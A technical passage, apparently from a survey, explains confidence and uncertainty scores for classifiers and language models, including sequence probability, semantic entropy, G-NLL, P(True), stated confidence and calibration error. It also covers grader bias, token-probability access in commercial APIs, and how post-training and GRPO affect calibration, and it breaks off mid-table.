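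Another option is to change only how a classifier is trained. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) proposes a training loss for ordinary softmax classifiers and reports lower calibration error than standard training when labelled data are limited. The trained classifier still outputs softmax probabilities directly, without a separate likelihood calculation for each class.

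## Scoring the answer of a language model

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a language model builds its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can express the same answer in many ways. "Canberra", "It is Canberra" and "Australia's capital is Canberra" all give the same correct answer, and the model divides its probability among them. Confidence scores differ in how they deal with this, how much extra computation they take, and whether they need the model's token probabilities, which many companies don't reveal.

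### Sequence probability and length

The sequence probability of an answer y to a question x is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each of its T tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

A sequence probability is a product of token probabilities, each at most 1, so long answers tend to have low sequence probabilities. Length normalisation corrects for this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, p(y | x)^(1/T), where T is the number of tokens in the answer. Perplexity is 1 divided by that mean, so low perplexity indicates high confidence. After normalisation, a long answer can score higher than a short one that has a higher sequence probability.

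| Answer | Sequence probability | Length-normalised | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens at 0.95 each | 0.36 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 tokens at 0.80 each | 0.51 | 0.80 | 1.25 |

A gate would release the short answer first if it used sequence probability, and the long one first if it used either of the other two measures.

Sequence probability and its length-normalised form can both mislead. Suppose a ten-token sentence contains nine predictable tokens with probability 1 and a name with probability 0.3. The sequence probability is 0.3, which reflects the uncertainty about the name. The length-normalised value is 0.89, because the predictable tokens raise the average. But the sequence probability is misleadingly low when the name is certain and only the phrasing of the sentence is uncertain.

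### Entropy over strings and over meanings

Instead of scoring one answer, predictive entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all possible answers:

H = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x).

High entropy means low confidence. Summing over every possible answer is infeasible, so in practice the system estimates the entropy by sampling several answers and averaging −log p(y | x) over them.

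Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.45, "It is Canberra" 0.35 and "Sydney" 0.20. The predictive entropy is 1.05 nats (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Most of this comes from the choice between two ways of saying Canberra. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes that part in three steps:

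1. The system samples several answers to the same question.
2. A second model, which judges whether one text implies another, groups the answers that mean the same thing.
3. The system adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy over the groups.

In the example, the groups have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, and the entropy falls to 0.50 nats. A discrete version uses the share of samples in each group instead of token probabilities. If eight of ten samples give Canberra as the answer and two give Sydney, the entropy is also 0.50 nats.

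### The single-sequence measure

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue that a single answer can be enough to estimate a model's uncertainty. They start from proper scoring rules. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a probability forecast once the outcome is known, and it is proper if forecasting the true probabilities gives the lowest average penalty. One can measure a model's uncertainty as the average penalty when its distribution is the forecast and its own sampled answers are the outcomes.

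The usual choice is the logarithmic score, whose penalty for an answer y is −log p(y | x). Its average is the predictive entropy. The zero-one score instead has a penalty of 0 if the sampled answer is the model's single most likely answer, y*, and 1 otherwise. The model produces y* with probability p(y* | x), so the average penalty is

1 − p(y* | x).

In the Canberra example, this quantity is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. It ranks answers in the same order as −log p(y* | x), which is easier to compute. So the sequence probability, which earlier researchers had used as a simple baseline, follows from the same theory as entropy, as long as it is the probability of the most likely answer.

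Finding the most likely answer would require searching an enormous number of sequences. Aichberger and colleagues approximate it with greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, and call the result G-NLL. Greedy decoding can miss the most likely answer. For example, the first token might be A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. If A has two equally likely continuations, each full answer starting with A has probability 0.30. If B has only one possible continuation, that answer has probability 0.40, but greedy decoding never reaches it because it picks A first.

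The researchers simulated models with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and answers four tokens long, which made it possible to check every answer. Greedy decoding usually found an answer almost as probable as the most likely one. Estimates of entropy from a few samples varied a lot, partly because entropy also depends on rare answers that a small sample misses.

They then tested the scores on six language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and three datasets covering trivia, school mathematics and questions typed into Google. The table gives the AUROC for ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

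| Score | Extra sampled answers | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 10 | 0.677 |
| Length-normalised predictive entropy | 10 | 0.689 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.690 |
| Length-normalised semantic entropy | 10 | 0.703 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 10 | 0.707 |
| G-NLL | none | 0.721 |

G-NLL beat every sampling method in 13 of 18 settings. Three of its five losses were on the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter model, the largest and most like a deployed assistant. Its average lead of 0.014 is small, but it takes much less computation because it uses only the answer the system would give anyway.

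None of the scores worked well on full-sentence answers. G-NLL's AUROC ranged from 0.562 to 0.649 across the six models, compared with 0.699 to 0.728 for short phrases graded the same way.

### What sequence probability confuses

The weak results on sentences are to be expected, because sequence probability mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about content. Suppose a model puts nearly all its probability on one fact but splits it evenly among five equally good phrasings. Each sentence then has a probability of about 0.2. On another question, the model may give a probability of 0.45 to an answer with only one phrasing and spread the rest over different answers. Sequence probability ranks the second answer higher. Semantic entropy corrects this but requires sampling. A remedy that takes less computation is to request a short phrase, score that, and write the full sentence afterwards.

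Sequence probability also can't distinguish truth from an often repeated falsehood, and neither can semantic entropy. If nine of ten samples name Sydney as the capital of Australia, the discrete semantic entropy is 0.33 nats, which indicates more confidence than the 0.50 nats for the mostly correct answers above.

The derivation of G-NLL shows why. The full average penalty has a second term, which measures how much the model disagrees with other models that the same training data could have produced. Aichberger and colleagues leave it out, as most researchers do, because estimating it would mean averaging over many possible versions of a model with billions of parameters. Even this term would not reveal a falsehood that every version learned from the data.

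Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, present likelihood-based scores as a way to catch confabulations, the false answers that a model makes up when it is uncertain. Catching errors that a model makes with high confidence requires another source of information, such as a search of reliable documents.

### Asking the model to check its answer

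Another approach shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true. P(True), which Saurav Kadavath and colleagues described in 2022, is the probability that the model's next token is "True". Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, computes it as

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False")),

counting variants such as "TRUE" together. The method takes a second, short run of the model. Because the question has only two possible replies, the many ways of phrasing the original answer no longer split the probability.

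Phalod compared P(True) with both forms of sequence probability on two multiple-choice tests. ARC-Challenge contains difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. For the likelihood scores, the model scored the text of every option, and the confidence was the top option's share after a softmax over the option scores. The table shows AUROC values.

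| Model | ARC: normalised | ARC: sequence | ARC: P(True) | TruthfulQA: normalised | TruthfulQA: sequence | TruthfulQA: P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |
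| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |

On the science questions, P(True) gave the best ranking for the three more accurate models. The other two were right only 28 percent of the time, close to guessing among four options, so there was little knowledge for any score to reflect. On TruthfulQA, P(True) ranked answers less well than sequence probability for all five models. A plausible reason is that a model that has learned a misconception will also rate it as true when asked to check, although the two question sets differ in other ways.

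P(True) can also depend on the wording of the check. When Phalod rephrased the check as an audit, the AUROC for Qwen-1.5B on TruthfulQA rose from 0.548 to 0.620. The new wording made little difference for the three better models on the science questions.

The AUROC values exaggerate the practical advantage of P(True), because the two scores were applied to different answers. P(True) was applied to the option with the highest normalised likelihood, and sequence probability to the option with the highest sequence probability. With Phi-2 on the science questions, P(True) had the better AUROC, but sequence probability had the lower error rate averaged over coverage levels (0.233 against 0.275), probably because the option it ranked highest was correct more often.

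The extra run for P(True) seems worthwhile for Qwen-7B on the science questions. With an error limit of 10 percent, the system could answer 46 percent of the questions using P(True) and 33 percent using sequence probability. On TruthfulQA, with the same limit, it could answer 0.3 percent using P(True) and 12 percent using sequence probability. A developer should therefore test P(True) on the intended task before adopting it.

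### Confidence stated in words

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is and use the number it writes. This works with any model, including those whose token probabilities are hidden. But the numbers are often nearly useless for ranking answers. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small instruction-tuned models asked for a percentage report near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

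Token probabilities, when available, can partly make up for the coarseness of a written confidence number. A model that writes "95" also gave some probability to other digits, and *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) uses those probabilities to compute a finer score. In one comparison, a gate had to reject 28.1 percent of cases to reach 98 percent accuracy with the finer score, and 39.7 percent with the written number.

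Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked what stated confidence measures. Four models without a separate reasoning stage answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. They were later given their answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". They had not been told about this choice when they gave the rating.

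The token probability of the chosen option separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, depending on the model and test. When the model stated its confidence, the AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.65 on a labelled scale and 0.51 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 100. Stated confidence predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probability showed no consistent difference between these two uses.

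This gap alone doesn't prove that stated confidence contains more than an estimate of correctness. If the model decides whether to answer by comparing a noisy estimate with a threshold, the estimate will predict that decision better than it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence shared with token probability. The remainder still predicted the decision, but it distinguished right from wrong answers hardly better than chance. A gate based on stated confidence may therefore largely reproduce the model's own willingness to answer.

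Other comparisons are less consistent. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3-8B on PopQA, which asks about many obscure facts, and used each score to choose 44.7 percent of the answers to release. With stated confidence, 57.1 percent of the released answers were wrong, compared with 60.5 percent for length-normalised token probability. Neither is much lower than the 68 percent error rate when every answer is released.

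*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence was less well calibrated than token probability on a multiple-choice test in African languages, with a calibration error of 0.561 against 0.429. The two were about equally well calibrated in English, but stated confidence ranked answers less well than token probability in both English and the African languages.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) offers one explanation for such disagreements. The probability of an answer depends on the text before it, and researchers don't all use the same text. Kim and Kang took answers from five open models on four datasets and computed the token probability of each answer after different prompts, keeping the answers, stated confidences and correctness labels fixed.

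| Score | Average AUROC | Average AURC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.496 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 | 0.392 |
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.444 |

On average, stated confidence looks better than token probabilities if one measures those probabilities after the bare question, but worse if one measures them after the original prompt. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt. This makes sense because a model that hasn't been asked for a short answer may be about to write a full sentence, which makes "Canberra" alone improbable even if the model knows the fact.

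The original prompt is the natural choice for a gate that scores a model's own answers, and it gave a better ranking than the bare question in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The threshold has to be set using scores computed with the same prompt, because the average token score rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the original prompt.

The confidence a model states also depends on how an answer is worded. When Kim and Kang gave models a correct answer in the dataset's standard spelling, the models stated confidence 0.114 higher than for another accepted form of the same answer. Their confidence in the standard answer was only 0.056 higher than in a plausible wrong answer to the same question, and it was identical for the two in 46 percent of pairs. Stated confidence may therefore be a poor basis for a gate when a model checks another system's answers.

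### How the grader changes the result

All these comparisons require someone, or some program, to decide which answers are correct. With free-text answers this is harder than it sounds. Many studies measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer and count it as correct above some cut-off. Suppose the reference is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The answer contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches. A common measure, the F1 score, combines the two proportions:

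F1 = 2 × (1 × 1/6) / (1 + 1/6) = 0.29.

With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the program marks this correct answer as wrong. Sequence probability also tends to be low for long answers, so this confidence measure appears to have detected an error.

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) call it a mutual bias when the grader and the confidence score both depend on answer length. They compared eight confidence scores under seven graders, with four models and four datasets. Counting the tokens in an answer was competitive with more sophisticated methods when the grader compared words, but came last when a language model judged the answer.

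Language-model judges also agreed best with four human annotators who each checked the same 450 answers. But a judge may share biases with a score that comes from the same model.

The cut-off for counting an answer as correct can matter as much as the grader. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, graded trivia answers from GPT-3.5-turbo by word overlap and varied the cut-off. The negative logarithm of sequence probability looked worse than the other scores at cut-offs below 0.2 and better than all of them above 0.8.

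Random grading errors do less damage than biased ones, because they pull the AUROC of every confidence score towards 0.5 without favouring any score, while biased errors can change which score ranks highest. Ielanskyi and colleagues give a formula for the effect of random errors. If right and wrong answers are equally common and a grader mislabels a random 10 percent of them, an AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.74.

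To show how easily this happens, they picked the most favourable grader for each score and counted how often the score ranked in the top three. As a reference, they used the average of several language-model judges.

| Score | In the top three, reference | In the top three, favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised semantic entropy | 56% | 67% |
| G-NLL | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
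| P(True) | 25% | 38% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |

The choice of grader can make answer length look as good a confidence measure as length-normalised semantic entropy does under the reference grading. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing the AUROC with each of several judges and averaging the results. With one judge, the random variation could reach a standard deviation of 0.04 on a single dataset, and using four judges roughly halved the variation.

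These figures weaken the case that G-NLL is the most accurate score. Under the reference graders, it reached the top three less often than length-normalised semantic entropy, even though three researchers worked on both papers. The results of the original G-NLL test also depended on the grader, with an average AUROC for the same short answers of 0.83 with word overlap and 0.72 with a language-model judge. G-NLL remains a good default because it takes almost no extra computation. A score that needs more computation should have to beat it on the developer's own task, with graders that people have checked.

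### Which models reveal their token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all its token probabilities. Companies that offer a model only as an online service decide which of them users can see, and access has become less dependable.

OpenAI's service has rejected requests for the log probabilities of tokens (logprobs) from its reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, the restriction dates back to o1-preview. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

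Turning reasoning off can make token probabilities available. A developer reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models returned them with reasoning off, but returned an empty list when the developer also required a fixed output format. This is inconvenient for a gate, because software that processes labels automatically often relies on such a format.

According to OpenAI's guide to its newer models, developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI also lists this option for GPT-6.1 Terra. If OpenAI still provides token probabilities only when reasoning is off, they are unavailable for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. A developer would have to test the other three models, because they may not return token probabilities even with reasoning off.

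Google introduced token probabilities for Gemini and then restricted them within about a year. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them on the company's Vertex AI platform as a tool for building more reliable applications. A later thread on Google's forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reports that requests for token probabilities from the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked and then began to fail with a message that the models didn't support the feature. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, had the same problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned the probabilities.

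The choice of scores therefore depends on the model.

| Score | Extra computation | Needs token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, perplexity, G-NLL | none | yes |
| Predictive entropy | several sampled answers | yes |
| Semantic entropy | several sampled answers, plus grouping | yes |
| Discrete semantic entropy | several sampled answers, plus grouping | no |
| P(True) | one short run | yes |
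| Stated confidence | a few tokens or one short run | no |

When token probabilities are unavailable, discrete semantic entropy is probably the best starting point. It was the strongest sampling method in the test by Aichberger and colleagues. One can also approximate P(True) by asking the model to check its answer several times and counting how often it replies "True".

Even if companies revealed the token probabilities of reasoning models, those of the final answer might not be very informative. Once a model has written "so the capital must be Sydney", it will give Sydney as its answer with probability close to 1, even though another run might reason its way to Canberra. A gate should instead use the probability of the answer averaged over all the lines of reasoning the model might have followed. One can estimate this by running the model several times and counting the answers, but this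 can take a lot of computation, since every sample includes a full round of reasoning.

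## Calibration and the effect of training on confidence

Chow's rule needs confidence scores close to the true probability of being correct, but many of the scores above aren't probabilities. Softmax and token probabilities are often too high. Developers can correct these scores with labelled examples, but this rarely changes which answers rank highest. For language models, some training methods that raise accuracy also make confidence less informative.

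### Expected calibration error

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence. For each bin they take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy. They then average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, which fall into three bins.

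| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Middle | 300 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| High | 500 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.10. The classifier is slightly underconfident in the low bin and overconfident in the other two.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin, it would be only 0.08, because the underconfident predictions would offset some of the overconfident ones. Some researchers use bins of equal width and others use bins with equal numbers of predictions, so ECE values from different papers are hard to compare.

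The ECE does not measure ranking, whereas the Brier score also depends on how well confidence separates better predictions from worse ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all 1,000 predictions had a confidence of 0.725, the overall accuracy, the Brier score would be 0.199. If each prediction's confidence were the accuracy of its bin, the score would be 0.185. The ECE would be zero in both cases.

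### Temperature scaling and logistic calibration

Temperature scaling divides a classifier's logits by the same positive number T before the softmax. A T above 1 spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. The photograph with logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and fox had a top probability of 0.84. With T = 2, the logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the top probability falls to 0.63, but the predicted label is still cat. Developers usually choose the T that gives the correct labels the highest average log-probability on examples kept out of training.

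Logistic calibration turns any single score s into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b))).

Platt scaling converts a score s into a probability using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−(as + b))). John Platt described it in 1999 for support vector machines, an older type of classifier. Developers fit a and b to examples marked as correct or wrong. The method suits scores that aren't probabilities, such as the logit margin or the logarithm of a sequence probability. With a = 0.8 and b = −0.5, a margin of 2 becomes a probability of 0.75 and a margin of 4 becomes 0.94.

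These methods fit only one or two parameters, so they need little data but can't correct every pattern of error. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it fits a step function that never decreases. Histogram binning replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin.

### Why the ranking stays the same

When a is positive, logistic calibration always turns a higher raw score into a higher probability, so it can't change the order of the predictions.

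For simplicity, we can assume that every prediction in the three bins has the average confidence of its bin. An increasing map could then lower the ECE from 0.10 to zero by sending 0.50 to 0.55, 0.75 to 0.65 and 0.96 to 0.84. The risk-coverage curve would not change. Releasing only the high bin would still give 50 percent coverage and 16 percent selective risk, and adding the middle bin would still give 80 percent coverage and 23 percent selective risk.

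Correcting the scores does change the effect of a fixed threshold. A threshold of τ = 0.70 releases 800 predictions with the raw scores and 500 with the corrected scores. Under Chow's payoffs, the corrected gate raises the average payoff from 0.055 to 0.070, because it withholds the middle bin, where only 65 percent of answers are right. A developer who instead chose the threshold by measuring errors on labelled data could get the same gate from either set of scores.

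The argument requires a single, strictly increasing map. Fitting separate corrections for daylight and night photographs could change the combined ranking. Histogram binning creates ties. All 500 predictions in the high bin would get a score of 0.84, so the gate could no longer pick out the best 100. For this reason, Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning for selective classification. They describe isotonic regression as preserving the order, but its flat steps can also create ties.

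### When temperature changes the order

With two classes, the top softmax probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−margin / T)), so changing the temperature T never changes the order of the inputs by confidence. With three or more classes, changing T can reorder them, and Rabanser and Papernot give an example.

| Logits | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
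| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

At T = 1, the near-tie between the top two classes keeps the second input's confidence low. A higher temperature gives more weight to classes that score further below the top one. The first input has two classes fairly close to its top one, so its confidence falls more than the second input's, and a gate would now release the second input first.

Two inputs swap ranks if their confidence curves cross at a temperature between 1 and the chosen T. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are very rare because the curves cross only at isolated temperatures. That conclusion is too strong, since T doesn't have to equal the crossing temperature for a swap to happen. Experiments are needed to show how often swaps happen. In 2023, Ido Galil and colleagues, and separately Cattelan and Silva, reported small improvements in ranking from temperature scaling.

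### The gap to a perfect ranking

If calibration can't improve the ranking much, it helps to know what could. Rabanser and Papernot study the gap in accuracy between a perfect ranking and the actual gate at the same coverage. For the first section's list of ten predictions, at 60 percent coverage, a perfect ranking is 100 percent accurate and the actual gate is 83.3 percent accurate, a gap of 16.7 percentage points. Averaged over all coverages, the gap equals the excess AURC.

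They bound the gap by the sum of five terms:

- Label noise is the chance that even the best possible answer is wrong, because identical inputs can have different labels.
- Model limits are the extra errors of a classifier that is too simple to represent the best rule.
- Ranking error is the accuracy lost by releasing the wrong cases. In the earlier example of four kinds of photographs, a gate that released snapshots when it could have released the same number of close-ups would lose more than 9 percentage points.
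- Sampling error comes from measuring on a limited number of examples. Halving it takes four times as many.
- The remainder covers imperfect training, distribution shift, tied scores and noise in setting the threshold.

The decomposition is more useful as a checklist than as a formula. For labels 0 and 1, the term for model limits is the average difference between the chance that the answer is right and the chance that the label is 1. These chances are equal whenever the model answers 1, even if that answer is usually wrong. Suppose the label is 1 in 30 percent of cases, the inputs contain no clue to it, and the model always answers 1. At 30 percent coverage, a perfect ranking makes no errors and the model is right 30 percent of the time, so the gap is 70 points. Label noise accounts for 30 points, and the terms for model limits and ranking error are both zero, so the bound fails even with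 unlimited data and no shift.

The experiments don't depend on this formula, since they vary one cause at a time. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot compared several ways of scoring the same kind of network.

| Network and score | ECE | Excess AURC |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, softmax probability | 0.142 | 0.086 |
| Small network, temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.085 |
| Small network, self-adaptive training | 0.116 | 0.081 |
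| Small network, ensemble of five | 0.019 | 0.065 |
| ResNet-18, softmax probability | 0.052 | 0.033 |
| ResNet-18, ensemble of five | 0.034 | 0.026 |

Temperature scaling removed 94 percent of the small network's calibration error but left the excess AURC almost unchanged. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, can change how inputs rank by confidence. It reduced the excess AURC by about a quarter but required five times the computation. Self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples during training, helped a little.

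ResNet-18 has a much smaller excess than the small network, but this doesn't mean it ranks better, because the excess AURC depends heavily on accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot's results for language models can be misleading for the same reason. They compared two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and on the ARC-Challenge science questions. The excess fell from 0.107 for the smaller model to 0.082 for the larger on MMLU, and from 0.114 to 0.091 on ARC-Challenge. They attribute this drop to the larger model's greater capacity.

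The larger model was also more accurate, scoring 74.5 percent on MMLU and 68.9 percent on ARC-Challenge, compared with 59.6 and 56.2 percent for the smaller one. If a model has accuracy a on a large test set, ranking its answers at random gives an excess AURC of −a × ln a. Dividing the model's excess AURC by this value gives its normalised AURC, which was 0.35 for the smaller model and 0.37 for the larger one on MMLU, and 0.35 for both on ARC-Challenge. By this measure, the larger model was no better at ranking its answers.

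Rabanser and Papernot also split MMLU by how well humans and language models agreed on the answers. The smaller Gemma model had an excess of 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. An arbitrary ranking has an excess of at most 0.37 at any accuracy, so the model's ranking of the noisiest questions was close to arbitrary. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the poor ranking to label noise, though questions that cause disagreement may also be hard.

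One proposed test for avoidable ranking error is to train a small network to predict, from the classifier's internal features, whether each answer is wrong. If this network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the features contain information that the confidence score lacks. On CIFAR-100, the network did much better than softmax probability, with or without temperature scaling, but barely better than an ensemble.

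### Language models before and after post-training

Developers turn a base language model into an assistant through post-training, which includes instruction tuning on example conversations and reinforcement learning. By 2023, Kadavath and colleagues, OpenAI in its report on GPT-4, and others had found that base models gave fairly well-calibrated probabilities and that post-training made the calibration worse. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that the confidence an assistant stated in words was better calibrated than its token probabilities. One explanation, which Jixuan Leng and colleagues proposed in 2025, is that the reward models used in post-training give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are correct.

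The pattern persists in newer open models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the ECE of six models on MMLU and separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, which marks the user's and assistant's turns.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
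| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131 on average, and the chat format added another 0.027. But average accuracy also rose, by 3.7 percentage points from post-training and another 1.1 from the chat format. After post-training, the larger model in each family was better calibrated than the smaller one.

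The chat format matters partly because the models assign higher confidence to an answer when it appears as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn and measured the models' confidence in it. On average, confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by 0.16 with P(True), 0.18 with a stated percentage and 0.27 with phrases such as "somewhat high".

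This suggests that an easy correction is to present the model's answer as if the user had written it. Doing so lowered the ECE by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 for the three methods. A gate may benefit less, because it scores only the option that the model chose. The researchers asked about all four options for each question, three of which are wrong, so anything that lowers confidence across the board will tend to lower the ECE. The test does not show that the correction improves the ranking of right answers above wrong ones.

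### Overconfidence from reinforcement learning

Many recent models get much of their skill in mathematics and programming from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and an automatic checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then makes solutions with above-average reward more likely and the others less likely.

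This objective gives the model no reason to keep its probabilities calibrated. Suppose a model can't distinguish between certain yes-or-no questions, and the answer is yes for 60 percent of them. If it answers yes with probability q, its average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q),

which is highest at q = 1. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on the correct answers, minimises the average of −log p for the correct answer and has its lowest loss at q = 0.6. So reinforcement learning pushes the model towards certainty in a case where a calibrated probability is 0.6.

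Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that several models were already badly overconfident on mathematics. Every model they tested had an ECE above 0.3 on problems from the AMC, an American school competition. They then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, and its average confidence, measured by token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The table shows averages over five sets of mathematics problems.

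| Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Error in overconfident bins | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 |

The ECE improved even though the model became more overconfident, because the model was also right more often, which justified more of its high confidence. The third row includes only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Its values can exceed the ECE only if Ma and colleagues divided by the number of predictions in those bins, but their formula divides by the total number of predictions.

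The fall in AUROC is the more serious problem for a gate, because applying an increasing function to the confidence values cannot reverse it. Temperature scaling or logistic calibration might make those values more accurate, but wrong answers would still rank too high.

*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline and explains it by comparing correct and wrong solutions to the same problem. For each pair, the difference is the correct solution's average log-probability per token minus the wrong one's. Training with a simplified form of GRPO increases the sum of these differences, so it gains as much from widening a difference that is already positive as from correcting a negative one.

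Suppose two pairs have differences of 5 and −1. Changing them to 8 and −2 raises the sum from 4 to 6, which counts as progress, even though the second pair is now misranked by a larger margin. The proof shows only that GRPO doesn't guarantee a better ranking, so the experiments are still the main evidence that the ranking gets worse.

### What the final answer token measures

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, tested whether the probability of the final answer token still reflects a model's uncertainty about its answer when the model reasons before answering. They used three Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and content moderation.

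Across 64 sampled responses to each question, between 95 and 99.9 percent of the final answer tokens had a probability above 0.99, though the models are right only about 67 to 82 percent of the time on such tasks. When a model's reasoning was replaced with reasoning from a different question that had led to a different option, the model switched to that option in 92 to 100 percent of cases, again with a probability close to 1.

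The probability of the final token therefore measures how clearly the reasoning reached a conclusion, not whether the conclusion is right. The model was nearly certain even when the reasoning was about another question. This also limits how much GRPO can improve calibration, because GRPO works by favouring some sampled responses over others, and almost none of the samples had moderate confidence.

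Yaldiz and colleagues also compared training methods. Averaged over the three models and four test sets, models trained with supervised fine-tuning had an accuracy of 83.2 percent and an ECE of 0.063. Models trained with GRPO were more accurate, at 86.0 percent, but worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.133. However, the supervised models answered directly and the GRPO models reasoned first, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from that of the reasoning.

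Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, come closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. They tested models that answer questions about images, including Qwen3-VL-8B with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and a version of that model trained to reason. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for an arbitrary one. Agreement is the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common answer.

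| Test | Sequence probability: direct | Sequence probability: told to reason | Sequence probability: reasoning model | Agreement: direct | Agreement: told to reason | Agreement: reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |
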